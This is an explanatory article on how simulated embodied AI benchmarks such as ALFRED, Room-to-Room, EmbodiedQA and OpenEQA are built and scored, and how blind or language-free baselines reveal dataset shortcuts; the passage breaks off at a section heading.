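# Dataset artifacts and benchmark validity in simulated embodied tasks

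## How simulated household and robot benchmarks are built and scored

An embodied agent is a system that sees part of its surroundings through a camera, moves around, and changes things. Researchers often test such agents in simulation, where a virtual kitchen resets instantly and every agent gets the same start. A simulated embodied benchmark is a fixed collection of these tests, called episodes. Each episode puts the agent in a virtual home or in control of a virtual robot arm, gives it an instruction in ordinary language, and lets it act until it stops or runs out of steps. A program then inspects the simulated world and records a pass or a fail. The main score is usually the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent passes this final check in full.

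Readers tend to take that number as a measure of grounded competence, the ability to choose actions by linking the instruction to the objects and states actually present. Whether it is depends on how the benchmark was built. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, treats a benchmark as the output of a production line. Rooms, object models, task templates, language, demonstrations, success conditions and evaluation scripts come from different stages, and each can fail in its own way. An artifact is a regularity or error that comes from how the dataset was made, not from the task being tested. Some artifacts create a shortcut, a way to score well without the ability the benchmark was designed to measure. If every training instruction that mentions a potato also ends at the microwave, an agent can learn to heat potatoes without attending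 to the word "heat". Other artifacts lower scores, as when an instruction names the wrong object and a competent agent fails because it followed the instruction.

### One ALFRED episode, from creation to score

ALFRED (Action Learning From Realistic Environments and Directives) is a household benchmark set in 120 rooms of the AI2-THOR simulator, with thirty each of kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms. Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *ALFRED* and built its episodes in a sequence of steps. In one example, a hot potato slice has to end up on a counter top.

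A sampling program defines each episode by picking a task type, a room, an object, a destination and, for stacking tasks, a second object. There are seven task types: placing an object; placing two of them; stacking one object in another and moving both; cleaning, heating or cooling an object before placing it (three types); and examining an object under a lamp. Each type specifies what must be true at the end of the episode, with blanks for the objects and places, but not the steps to get there. The sampler favours values that are still rare in the collection, which is meant to make it less effective for an agent to ignore the instruction and carry out whatever task is common in that setting.

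Once the blanks are filled with "heat and place", "potato slice", "counter top" and a particular kitchen, the program places the objects and the agent at random, within common-sense limits (a fork may start inside a drawer, but an apple may not). A planner then receives the complete state of the scene, including every object's position, and exact rules for what each action does, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. For the potato, this means fetching a knife, slicing the potato, putting the knife down, taking a slice to the microwave, heating it and carrying it to the counter. If the planner finds no solution, or an action fails when the simulator runs it, the program abandons the episode. Otherwise, it records the successful run as an expert demonstration, whose steps serve as the gold plan, the reference sequence that the dataset treats as correct. Shridhar and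 colleagues generated three demonstrations, with different starting positions, for each of 2,685 parameter combinations, for a total of 8,055 demonstrations averaging 50 actions each.

Language was added only at this stage. Crowd workers watched a video of the demonstration, cut into segments at the planner's sub-goals, and wrote an instruction to a "smart robot" for each segment, plus a sentence summing up the goal. Together these form a directive, the text that the agent receives for the episode. At least three workers described each demonstration, and the dataset holds 25,743 directives. In one potato episode from the dataset, the three goal sentences are nearly identical ("Put a cooked potato slice on the counter" is typical), but the step-by-step instructions differ. One worker tells the robot to pick up a yellow-handled knife from a round table with a tablecloth. Another calls the same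 table gray and says the knife is between the lettuce and the apple.

A second group of workers read the three directives side by side, without the video, and judged whether all three described the same actions and, if not, which one differed most. When a majority picked the same directive, it was dropped and a new worker wrote a replacement. Typical errors in the rejected directives were writing "egg" instead of "potato" or "left" instead of "right". This procedure is good at finding a directive that differs from the other two, but it cannot detect a mistake that all three writers share, because nobody at this stage compares the text with the video. Such mistakes could therefore pass into the released data.

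Unlike the planner, the agent under test has no map or list of objects. It receives only the directive and its own camera view. It chooses among 13 actions: five that move it or tilt its camera, seven that handle objects (pick up, put, open, close, switch on, switch off, slice), and one that ends the episode. To handle an object, it must also mark that object's pixels in the image. The episode ends early after 1,000 steps or more than ten failed actions, such as walking into a wall. Because the planner knew where objects were, its demonstrations contain no searching. They go straight to a knife that the agent may have to search for, so an agent that learns by copying them never sees an example of searching.

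### Success, partial success, and new rooms

Shridhar and colleagues score the end state of the episode. The potato task has four conditions:

1. a potato is in slices;
2. a potato slice is hot;
3. a potato slice rests on a counter top;
4. the slice on the counter top is the hot one.

An episode counts as a success only if all four conditions hold at the end. Goal-condition success gives partial credit by scoring an episode *c/C* when *c* of its *C* conditions hold at the end, and the benchmark reports the average over episodes. An agent that slices the potato and carries a cold slice to the counter meets the first and third conditions, so it scores 2/4, or 50%, on goal-condition success and 0 on success. The conditions overlap, so failing to heat the slice leaves two of the four unmet. ALFRED tasks have 2.55 conditions on average, which makes partial credit coarse.

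The check passes if any hot slice is on any counter top. Two of the three workers in the real episode told the robot to set the slice down in front of a blue plate, but the check does not test for the plate. It does not test the route either, although a weighted version of each metric deducts credit for taking more steps than the expert.

Test episodes are divided into seen splits, which use new demonstrations and directives in rooms from the training data, and unseen splits, which use rooms the agent has never entered. ALFRED's training data covers 108 rooms. Its seen test split has 1,533 directives in 107 of those rooms, and its unseen test split has 1,529 directives in eight others. The best of the original baseline models succeeded in 4.0% of seen test episodes and 0.4% of unseen ones, while its goal-condition success fell only from 9.4% to 7.0%. The model could evidently meet some goal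 conditions in unfamiliar rooms but rarely finish a task there. Five people using the same controls succeeded on 91% of 100 directives from the unseen split. Most of the directives are therefore clear enough for a person to follow, though the result doesn't show whether the other 9% failed because of human mistakes or faulty episodes. "Unseen" refers only to the rooms, since the split uses the same seven task types as the training data.

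### The other suites

Two older benchmarks test movement without object handling. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) presented Room-to-Room, for which crowd workers wrote 21,567 route descriptions for 7,189 paths through panoramic photographs of 90 real buildings. The agent moves between viewpoints and succeeds if it chooses to stop less than three metres from the goal. *Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2017) presented EmbodiedQA, which places the agent at a random spot in a virtual house with a question such as what colour the car is. A program generated the benchmark's more than 5,000 questions from templates, across more than 750 houses, and the designers removed questions whose answers were too predictable, such as which room the refrigerator is in.

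TEACh and ALFWorld are closely related to ALFRED. For *TEACh* (2021), Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues recorded 3,047 sessions in which a human Commander, who could look up the task and the location of objects, guided a human Follower by text chat through one of 12 kinds of chore. The demonstrations are longer than ALFRED's, at about 130 Follower actions, and include people's mistakes and corrections. TEACh adapts its metrics from ALFRED's. ALFWorld, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), pairs ALFRED's scenes with text games. In the text version, the agent reads a list of nearby objects, so it needs no vision, and replies with commands such as "heat" or "go to", each of which stands for several simulator actions. ALFWorld keeps six of ALFRED's task types and leaves out slicing.

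The remaining suites involve robot arms. An arm's trained controller is called a policy. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large pretrained models that map camera images and an instruction to robot actions.

- **LIBERO.** Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) designed *LIBERO* to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and should not forget the earlier ones. It has 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Three suites of ten tasks vary the spatial layout, the object or the goal, and a fourth, of 100 tasks, mixes all of these; the ten longest tasks in it form LIBERO-Long.
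- **CALVIN.** Mees, Hermann and colleagues (2021) built *CALVIN* around four versions of a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, lights and coloured blocks. Its training data is 24 hours of people steering the arm as they pleased. At test time the policy receives chains of five instructions drawn from 34 tasks, and papers such as *Diffusion Trajectory-guided Policy for Long-horizon Robot Manipulation* (2025) report the average number completed over 1,000 chains. The hardest setting trains on three desks and tests on the fourth.
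- **SimplerEnv.** This suite reproduces real robot set-ups in simulation, so that researchers can test policies trained on real-world recordings without a physical robot. *Chain of World* (2026), a paper on robot policies, credits it with a strong correlation with real-robot performance.
- **RoboCasa.** The tasks take place in kitchens, and a program generates the scenes and objects. This gives much more visual variety than a handful of fixed tables.
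- **RoboTwin 2.0.** Here the policy controls two arms. The suite applies strong domain randomization, meaning that it deliberately varies the scenes at random.

Researchers use some of these suites much more than others. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, an audit of all five robot-arm suites, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) counted 79 papers reporting LIBERO results in March 2026 alone.

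### Two questions about validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a widely applicable checklist for agent tests and names two kinds of validity that a benchmark score depends on. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity means that the check correctly tells success from failure.

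Their clearest cases come from outside robotics. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returns empty responses passes these tasks, and it scored 38% on the airline tasks, ahead of an agent built on the language model GPT-4o. It passes without applying any ticketing rules, so task validity fails. In SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair faults in software, an incorrect repair can pass the task's tests. The task itself may be sound, but outcome validity fails.

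Both kinds of failure can raise or lower a score. Task validity breaks when an episode has a shortcut, which inflates the score, or is impossible, which lowers it. A lax check passes bad runs, and a strict one fails good runs that differ from the reference. For benchmarks that compare end states, as ALFRED does, Zhu and colleagues recommend that the reference include every state a successful agent could reach, and that the check cover irrelevant parts of the world as well as relevant ones. The potato rule does well on the first point, since any counter top counts, but less well on the second, since an agent that leaves every cupboard open still passes.

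A checker that rejects correct work needs a different repair from a task that an agent can solve without reading the instruction. Improving the checker or rewriting the instructions fixes at most one of these problems.

### What the existence of a shortcut proves

Jiang and colleagues count a score as evidence of an ability only if every policy that reaches a comparable score has that ability, so one counterexample is enough to disqualify the score. They found one for LIBERO, a small network that reaches a comparable score without using the instruction.

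A shortcut disproves the claim that all high scorers have the ability being tested, but it does not show that none of them do, or that any particular VLA took the shortcut. The audit compares this to a written driving test that people can pass by memorizing the answer key. Passing is then no longer evidence that someone can drive, though many of those who pass may drive perfectly well.

The more often agents without an ability score high on a benchmark, the weaker a high score is as evidence of that ability. In a hypothetical example, half of all agents are competent, and 95% of those score high. If only 10% of the others score high, a high score raises the probability that an agent is competent from 50% to about 90%. If a shortcut lets 90% of the others score high, the probability rises to just 51%. A purpose-built probe can show that a shortcut is available, but not how many ordinary agents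 use it. Estimating that requires testing the agents themselves, for instance by changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same and checking whether their behaviour changes. A failed probe doesn't establish that a benchmark is valid, either. The same kind of small network did poorly on RoboCasa, which rules out one simple way to score high, but there may be others.

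## Navigation and question answering without sight or without language

A direct way to look for a shortcut is to remove an input the task should require. An agent that follows written directions through an unfamiliar building should do badly without its camera, and just as badly without the directions. A unimodal baseline tests this with a model that receives no vision, or no language, in either training or testing. Researchers keep the published network's layers and parameter count but replace one input with zeros, retrain the network, and compare its score with the full model's. Retraining matters because a network that loses its images only at test time may fail because it has never met a blank image, whereas one trained without images can learn to use whatever else in the data predicts the right action.

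Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, wrote the full model as

*a*ₜ ← M(*V*ₜ, *L*, *a*ₜ₋₁; *W*)

At step *t*, the model M picks an action *a*ₜ from the current camera image *V*ₜ, the instruction or question *L*, its previous action *a*ₜ₋₁, and *W*, a little information about which moves are possible, such as whether a wall blocks the way forward. Three versions of the model have some of these inputs replaced with zeros. A + V (action history and vision) lacks *L*, A + L (action history and language) lacks *V*ₜ, and A (action history only) lacks both. All three keep *W*, so even a blind agent can tell when it is facing a wall.

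### Room-to-Room under two training regimes

On Room-to-Room, the route-following benchmark, Thomason and colleagues trained every version in two ways. In teacher forcing, the agent takes the correct action at each training step no matter what it predicted, so its views and previous actions always come from the correct route. In student forcing, the agent samples an action from its own predictions and carries it out, which often leads it off the route. It is then trained to choose the action that would put it on the shortest path to the goal. The table gives the percentage of validation routes that each version completed.

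| Inputs | Teacher forcing, seen buildings | Teacher forcing, unseen | Student forcing, seen buildings | Student forcing, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 27.1 | 19.6 | 38.6 | 21.8 |
| A + L (no vision) | 23.0 | 22.1 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| A + V (no language) | 21.2 | 16.6 | 30.6 | 13.3 |
| A (neither) | 18.5 | 17.1 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Scripted walk, no learning | 15.9 | 16.3 | 15.9 | 16.3 |

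With teacher forcing, the blind agent beats the full model in unseen buildings, 22.1% to 19.6%. With student forcing, the full model leads, 21.8% to 13.9%. Thomason and colleagues suggest that wandering off the route and training for longer helped the full model match words with views. But the full model gained only 2.2 points from the change, while the blind agent lost 8.2, so most of the reversal comes from the blind agent getting worse. This is probably because, under student forcing, a partly trained agent chose the previous action, which makes that action a poor guide to the next one. The right correction also depends on where the agent has strayed to, which a blind agent cannot see. When each uses the regime that suits it better, the two are nearly level at 22.1% for the blind agent and 21.8% for the full model.

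Version A, which receives only its action history, finishes 17.1% of routes in unseen buildings when trained with teacher forcing, only 2.5 points below the full model. It does this well because the correct routes are so regular. Thomason and colleagues tabulated the probability of each action given the previous one and found sharp peaks. Turning left immediately after turning right only undoes the turn, so the agent can learn never to do it. It can also learn to go forward for an average number of steps and stop. The goals are evidently close enough for this to work, since even the scripted walk, which picks a random direction and takes up to five steps forward, succeeds 16.3% of the time. The full model's 19.6% is 3.3 points higher than that.

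The problem persisted in better models. In *Are You Looking?*, Hu, Fried and colleagues (2019) retrained two leading Room-to-Room models of the time, Speaker-Follower and Self-Monitoring, with their visual features set to zero. In unseen buildings, the blind Speaker-Follower succeeded on 31.7% of routes under student forcing, compared with 29.0% for the sighted version. Under teacher forcing, the blind version succeeded on 35.2% and the sighted version on 29.0%. The sighted Self-Monitoring model outperformed its blind version by less than one percentage point under either training method. Student forcing alone therefore does not restore the benefit of vision.

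In buildings from the training data, by contrast, the sighted Speaker-Follower reached 53.3% with student forcing, against 29.7% for the blind one. The training data covers only 61 buildings, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the models learned what particular staircases look like, which doesn't help with a new one.

A blind agent can follow some directions because the benchmark's map lets it move from each fixed viewpoint to only a few neighbouring ones. If the instruction is to turn left at the couch, and only one place on the route allows a left turn, the agent doesn't need to find the couch. Hu and colleagues call this grounding in route structure. It does connect language to the surroundings, but in a much more limited way than the benchmark's photographs suggest.

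The photographs still hold useful information that these models did not use. When Hu and colleagues averaged the predictions of a sighted and a blind Self-Monitoring agent, the success rate in unseen buildings rose to 46.9%, compared with 43.5% for two sighted agents and 41.0% for two blind ones. The sighted and blind agents were evidently succeeding on different routes. Adding a third agent, which received the names of detected objects instead of raw image features, and training all three together raised the success rate to 51.9%. The blind scores therefore show how much of Room-to-Room an agent of that period could do without sight, but they do not show that sight is useless for the task.

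### Lopsided answers in EmbodiedQA

The answers in EmbodiedQA, a question-answering benchmark set in virtual houses, follow regular patterns. Thomason and colleagues tested question answering separately from navigation by giving the full model the last five images from the correct path, so that navigation errors could not affect its score. It answered 64.0% of questions correctly in unseen houses. A model given only the question reached 48.8%, and one given only the images reached 44.2%. Always giving the most common answer in the dataset scored 19.8%.

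The gap between 19.8% and 48.8% shows why the most common answer is too weak a comparison. Half of the correct answers to "What color is the bathtub?" in the dataset are "grey", so a model that has learned this can always answer "grey" and be right half the time without visiting a bathroom. The best guess differs for other objects, so one fixed answer for the whole benchmark misses this pattern. It appears only when answers are counted separately for each question. The images-only model exploits a related pattern by identifying a prominent colour or the type of room, which narrows the likely answers even without the question.

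The filter that Das and colleagues used against predictable questions let this one through. They measured how evenly each question's answers were spread, using normalized entropy, and dropped questions that scored below 0.5. On the usual definition, the normalized entropy of a question with *K* possible answers is

(−Σ *p* log₂ *p*) / log₂ *K*

where *p* is the share of each answer. It is 0 if the answer never varies and 1 if all answers are equally common. The threshold is lenient. Suppose that half of the bathtubs are grey and the rest are split evenly between two other colours. The normalized entropy is then 1.5/1.585, or about 0.95, so the question stays in comfortably although a blind guess is right half the time. A question with two possible answers would stay in even if one of them were right in 88% of houses.

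Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, compared question-only models with complete agents that had to walk to the object and then answer. Their simplest model finds the same question in the training data, or the one that shares the most words with it, and gives its most common correct answer. It rarely needs the nearest match, because only 6 of the 933 test questions are missing from the training data. This model scored 48.45%. Their other main model, which averages the question's word vectors and passes the result to a linear classifier, did slightly better.

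The complete agents' scores depended on how far from the object they started. The best of them, Neural Modular Control, answered 53.6% of questions correctly when it started 10 steps away, 46.2% from 30 steps and 44.3% from 50. It beat the word-averaging model only from the nearest starting point, and by no more than 3.4 points. From farther away, every complete agent did worse than the lookup table. The visual component was partly responsible, since even ideal navigation raised accuracy only to about 56%, some eight points above the lookup table.

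The blind word-averaging model did poorly on questions with varied answers. It got 9.1% right on questions such as what is next to an object in a given room, compared with 53.3% on colour questions and 51.7% on location questions. The "next to" questions make up only 2.4% of the training data, so some of the drop may come from having few training examples. Because they are so rare, they also have little influence on the overall score.

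In Thomason and colleagues' tests on EmbodiedQA, removing the question did not make navigation worse. Starting 30 steps from the object, the full navigation model stopped an average of 4.17 metres from it, and the version without language stopped an average of 4.11 metres from it. The full model was apparently heading for the sort of place where objects tend to be, whatever the question asked about.

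### Randomized scenes in IQUAD V1

IQUAD V1, a question-answering benchmark set in virtual kitchens, counters the answer prior by arranging objects randomly, so that the same question has different answers in different scenes. The questions ask whether an object is present, how many there are (from none to three), or whether one object is in another. Guessing the most common answer within each type is right 50% of the time for the two yes-or-no types and 25% for counting, or 41.7% on average.

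In Thomason and colleagues' tests in unseen rooms, the language-only model scored the same 41.7%. A vision-only model, given a map of every object in the scene but no question, scored 43.5%, and the full model scored 88.3%. Because this gap is so large, a high score is good evidence that a model combined the question with the scene. The score doesn't measure search ability, because the model already had the complete map.

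Balancing the answers does not remove other biases from a dataset. Thomason and colleagues also built a navigation test from a subset of the same questions, in which the agent has to approach the fridge, the garbage can or the microwave. An agent that was not given the question succeeded in 35.6% of episodes in kitchens from the training data, but in only 7.5% in new ones. If the three targets are about equally common, an agent could reach roughly 35.6% by learning where one of them stands in each familiar kitchen and always going there. Randomizing the objects that the answers depend on did not make the rooms harder to memorize.

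### Blind scores on recent benchmarks

Large pretrained models have changed how researchers run this test. Researchers can rarely retrain a commercial model without images, so they usually send it the question and leave the images out. The resulting score tends to understate what is possible without sight, partly because models often refuse to guess. VideoMME's designers reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored less than 15% on their video benchmark without video. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports 41.4% for the same model, and the difference is probably due to a slightly different prompt.

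A model that has not trained on a benchmark's questions cannot exploit the benchmark's quirks. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much this matters on VSI-Bench, which asks template questions about videos of real rooms. Qwen2-7B, a language model with no vision, scored 24.7 before any training on the benchmark. They then trained it on the text of four fifths of the test questions, with their answers, and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until it had been tested on every question. Its score rose to 42.7.

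*OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024), the best-known successor to EmbodiedQA, contains more than 1,600 questions that people wrote about over 180 real environments. A language model grades the free-text answers from 1 to 5, and the benchmark rescales the grades to 0 to 100. GPT-4 scored 33.5 without any view of the scene, about two thirds of the 49.6 that GPT-4V, the best agent at the time, scored with up to 50 video frames. People scored 86.8.

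When an agent with access to the scene declines to answer, OpenEQA substitutes the blind model's answer, so guesses made without observing the scene raise the agent's score. Majumdar and colleagues found that agents combining GPT-4 with written descriptions of the scene declined up to 55% of the time. One of these agents, which read a list of detected objects and their positions, scored 36.5, only three points above the blind GPT-4 that supplied its missing answers. The substitution hardly affects GPT-4V, which declined at most 12% of the time.

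The gap between blind GPT-4 and newer agents has widened. Wizwand, an aggregator site, lists Gemini 3 Flash at 76.8 on its results page *Embodied Question Answering on OpenEQA EM-EQA Episodes up to 32 frames*, so blind GPT-4 now reaches about 44% of a leading score. In the version where the agent has to explore for itself, blind GPT-4 scores 35.5, or 61% of the top score of 58.3 on Wizwand's *Embodied Question Answering on A-EQA 1.0 (test)*. Both percentages are probably too low, because GPT-4 is much older than the agents it is compared with, and a current language model would likely guess better.

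*Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by using the same model throughout. It tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, on 800 multiple-choice questions about routes through virtual houses. Random guessing would score 33.0%. The model scored 39.0% from the answer options alone, and 45.4% from the question, the options and the name of the target room. When it controlled the agent, it reached none of its 200 targets but still answered 45.5% of the questions correctly. It travelled about a metre per episode on average, and 172 episodes ended because it was judged stuck, under a strict rule that counted even turning on the spot to look around towards being stuck. With images from the correct route, the model scored 57.4%.

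After subtracting chance (33.0) from both scores, the blind score is about 51% of that last figure, or (45.4 − 33.0) / (57.4 − 33.0). So roughly half of the model's gain over guessing was available without images. The ratio of the raw scores, 79%, overstates the shortcut because guessing accounts for much of both.

The total also combines question types with very different results. When asked which room an object was in, the blind model scored 65.0% and the model with images from the correct route scored 65.4%. When asked how many rooms the robot had entered, the blind model scored 28.4% and the sighted one 68.1%. Much of this gap may not come from what the images show. Garg and colleagues noticed that the number of images supplied often equals the number of rooms, so counting the images without looking at them would score 59.5%.

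Another defect had the opposite effect. For some questions about whether an object had gone out of view by the end, the benchmark supplied only images in which the object was still visible. On that type of question, the model scored 39.6% with the supplied images and 61.8% with images it had gathered while mostly standing still.

Other recent benchmarks are much harder to answer by guessing. On *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a test of memory for first-person video, a blind language model scores 23.8%, where chance is 25%. *Lost on Campus* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 3D reconstructions of a real university campus to test six types of question about space and movement. Without images, Qwen3.5-27B stayed within four points of chance on four of the six types, and with images it scored between 43% and 72% on those four. The clear exception was naming the actions that led from one view to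 the next. Chance on that task is 16.7%, but always giving the most common answer scores 46.6%, and the model scored 44.2% without images, compared with 82.5% with them. The same imbalance in action sequences helped blind agents on Room-to-Room. On the planning benchmark in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol still scores 20.07 points without visual information, compared with 36.99 with it, although its accuracy on the four-choice questions falls to about chance.

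Route-following agents have also improved. In a newer version of Room-to-Room, the agent moves through continuous space in small steps and turns instead of choosing among a few fixed viewpoints. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) studied four current models with published success rates between about 54% and 65% on this version. They blurred a growing share of the images that each model had stored along the way, beginning with the oldest. With 90% of the images blurred, success fell from 56.0% to 35.8% for the most robust model and from 58.2% to 15.7% for the least robust, so these models clearly use what they have seen. They were also about as sensitive to parts of the image that people considered irrelevant as to the parts that mattered, and Makowski and colleagues list shortcuts as one possible reason. Because the study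 blurred images in finished models rather than retraining the models blind, it doesn't show how much of the 65% a blind model could learn to reach.

### Common sense as artifact or useful prior

Researchers disagree about how to interpret correct blind answers. Majumdar and colleagues take the blind scores on OpenEQA as a sign of "a large degree of regularity in the world". An agent that knows milk is usually in the fridge is better equipped for a home. Brown and colleagues count any pattern that makes the image unnecessary as a shortcut, whatever its source, if the test is meant to measure visual understanding. They distinguish knowledge-based shortcuts, which come from what a model learned about the world in pretraining, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, from statistical shortcuts, which come from the benchmark's own questions and answers. For instance, more than half of the counting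 questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2".

Statistical shortcuts are artifacts on either view. Homes don't generally contain two of most things, so an agent that learned this pattern from VSI-Bench would be wrong elsewhere. The grey bathtubs of EmbodiedQA are probably artifacts too, because they reflect the virtual houses rather than bathrooms in general. A model that learns such patterns in training can appear to have made progress. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 extra questions made with VSI-Bench's templates, and its score rose by 20.4 points with vision and by 18.8 without. They then removed the 54% of test questions that were easiest to guess from answer statistics. The trained model's score fell from 57.1 to 48.7 with vision and from 44.7 to 32.0 without.

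Knowledge that holds in real homes is a harder case, because whether an agent should rely on it depends on how the agent uses it. One of OpenEQA's example questions is whether there is any cayenne pepper left at home. An agent that uses common sense to look in the pantry first saves steps and still checks the facts. An agent that says yes without looking may be right in many homes, but it has not checked the one the person is asking about. A benchmark that scores only answers cannot distinguish a correct guess from an answer the agent has checked.

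IQUAD V1 arranges objects at random, so common sense is no help and the benchmark tests looking alone. However, it gives no credit for sensible searching, and its kitchens are less like real ones. A milder option is to keep ordinary homes and add some in which the usual answer is wrong. Garg and colleagues propose something similar, with objects in atypical rooms or shuffled room labels. If the kettle is in the bedroom, an agent that uses common sense as a starting point should cope, while one that relies on it for the answer will still say the kettle is in the kitchen.

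## Household plans that can be predicted from the instruction alone

An ALFRED agent has to find objects, change them and put them somewhere. To succeed, it must know which steps to take and be able to carry them out, and knowing the steps depends much less on what it sees. When Shridhar and colleagues released the benchmark, they checked whether it was open to the blind shortcuts that had worked on Room-to-Room and EmbodiedQA by training versions of their baseline model without images or without language. Both versions failed almost every episode. Within a year, however, a language model that received no images and only had to predict the steps could predict every one after the first for more than half of the goal sentences it was tested on.

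### Ablating a model that almost always fails

Without language, the baseline completed 0.2% of test episodes in both familiar and new rooms. Without vision, it completed none in familiar rooms and 0.2% in new ones. Shridhar and colleagues concluded that an agent needs both inputs to do the tasks.

The comparison is somewhat informative in familiar rooms, where the corresponding full model succeeded in 2.1% of the 1,533 test episodes, or about 32, against about three without language. In new rooms, the full model succeeded in only 0.5% of 1,529 episodes, or about eight, against about three for each reduced version. That difference of five episodes could easily be chance. Goal-condition success, which gives partial credit, was also similar in new rooms, at 7.1% for the full model and 6.6% for both reduced versions. An ablation measures how much performance drops when an input is removed, and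 a 0.5% success rate leaves little room for a drop.

Scores stay near zero because the tasks are long, even when a model is fairly good at many of the steps. An ALFRED episode has 7.5 sub-goals on average, such as going to the potato, picking it up and heating it, and the agent has to complete all of them. Shridhar and colleagues also tested each sub-goal separately, by moving the agent along the expert demonstration up to that point and then letting it take over. In new rooms, the full model averaged 45% across the eight kinds of sub-goal. If each sub-goal succeeded independently at that rate, an episode with 7.5 of them would succeed about 0.25% of the time.

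The sub-goal scores, in percent, are more informative. They deduct credit for taking more steps than the expert.

| Sub-goal | Familiar rooms, no language | Familiar rooms, full model | New rooms, no language | New rooms, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | 28 | 49 | 17 | 21 |
| Pick up | 22 | 32 | 9 | 20 |
| Put | 71 | 80 | 31 | 51 |
| Cool | 89 | 87 | 75 | 94 |
| Heat | 87 | 85 | 86 | 88 |
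| Clean | 64 | 82 | 13 | 21 |
| Slice | 19 | 23 | 8 | 14 |
| Switch on or off | 90 | 97 | 4 | 54 |

The model heated food about as well without language as with it. When it takes over from the expert, it is already standing at a microwave with food in its hand, and microwaves look much the same across kitchens, so the next step is obvious. Language makes more difference when the agent has to choose where to go in a familiar room. A step in the middle of an ALFRED episode often follows from the situation, but that doesn't mean an agent could finish a whole episode without its instruction, because the expert's moves have already revealed much of the task by the time the model takes over.

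The version without vision scored below 2% on every kind of sub-goal. This is weak evidence about planning, because an ALFRED agent has to mark an object's pixels before it can handle the object. A blind agent can only memorize where common objects, such as microwaves, tend to appear in the image, so it would fail most of the time even with a perfect list of steps.

### Predicting the steps from one sentence

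In *Visually-Grounded Planning without Vision*, Jansen (2020) separated planning the steps of a task from carrying them out. The model received only the sentence stating the goal, without images or step-by-step instructions. It produced a list of commands, each with one of eight actions (go to, pick up, put, cool, heat, clean, slice, toggle) and up to two arguments, usually an object and a place. A plan for heating a mug and putting it away might end with going to the microwave, heating the mug, going to the cabinet and putting the mug in the cabinet.

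Jansen fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 325 million parameters, on goal sentences paired with their gold plans. For comparison, Jansen also trained a recurrent neural network (RNN), an older and simpler type of model, on the same pairs. A whole plan counted as correct only if every command matched the command in the same position in the gold plan. The percentages below use the looser of Jansen's two matching rules, which accepts "lamp" for "desk lamp".

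| What has to match | RNN | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| First argument | 70.6 | 73.8 |
| Second argument | 61.4 | 65.1 |
| Complete command | 65.9 | 69.4 |
| Whole plan | 23.6 | 26.1 |
| Whole plan except the first command | 51.6 | 58.2 |

Both models nearly always predicted the right type of action for the next step, but were less reliable at predicting the object or location it applied to. The instruction usually specifies the object but rarely its location. GPT-2 got 84% of its "pick up" commands right, compared with 63% of its "go to" commands.

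The first command usually sends the agent to the first object's location. ALFRED's generator placed that object at random, so its location can't be determined from the instruction. When Jansen supplied this one piece of visual information and compared only the rest of the plan, GPT-2's score more than doubled, from 26.1% to 58.2%. By these figures, when the rest of the plan was right, GPT-2 had guessed the first location correctly about 45% of the time (26.1 / 58.2). Random placement within common-sense limits evidently still made some places much more likely than others.

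An agent whose plan matches the gold plan can still fail to complete the task. The best ALFRED agents of the time succeeded in fewer than 5% of unseen episodes, so the main obstacle was presumably finding and handling the objects. Jansen also traced some mismatches to faulty instructions or gold plans rather than prediction errors.

Most of the knowledge behind these predictions seems to come from ALFRED itself. The RNN had pretrained word vectors but none of GPT-2's broader language training, and it still matched 51.6% of plans after the first command. GPT-2 often put used cutlery in the fridge or the microwave, which common sense would not suggest but many of the gold plans do. *Let's Talk About Language! Investigating Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* lists "store a knife in a microwave" among ALFRED's unsafe instructions. In the terms that Brown and colleagues used for question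 answering, a model that predicts this step is using a statistical shortcut rather than knowledge of kitchens.

GPT-2 needs few examples to learn the pattern. With a tenth of the training data, it still matched everything after the first command in 44% of plans. With 1% of the data, or about four gold plans for each of ALFRED's seven task types, it did so in 8%. Jansen suggests that general knowledge from pretraining may account for some of that 8%.

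Near-duplicates may have raised these scores, since ALFRED has three demonstrations, and at least nine goal sentences, for each combination of task, objects and room. Jansen divided ALFRED's training data into new training, development and test sets of 7,793, 5,661 and 7,571 sentence-plan pairs, to leave the official test set untouched. The "unseen" cases in the results are therefore new pairs, not episodes from ALFRED's unseen rooms. Jansen does not say whether related demonstrations were kept in the same set. If the division was random, nearly every test sentence had a similar one in the training set, for the same task in the same room and often with much the same plan.

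Near-duplicates in the training set could account for a good part of GPT-2's score, but not all of it. With a tenth of the training set and a random split, only about a quarter of the test sentences would have a near-duplicate in training. Even if GPT-2 got all of those right, about 18 of its 44 points would have to come from other sentences.

### Varied sentences, few kinds of plan

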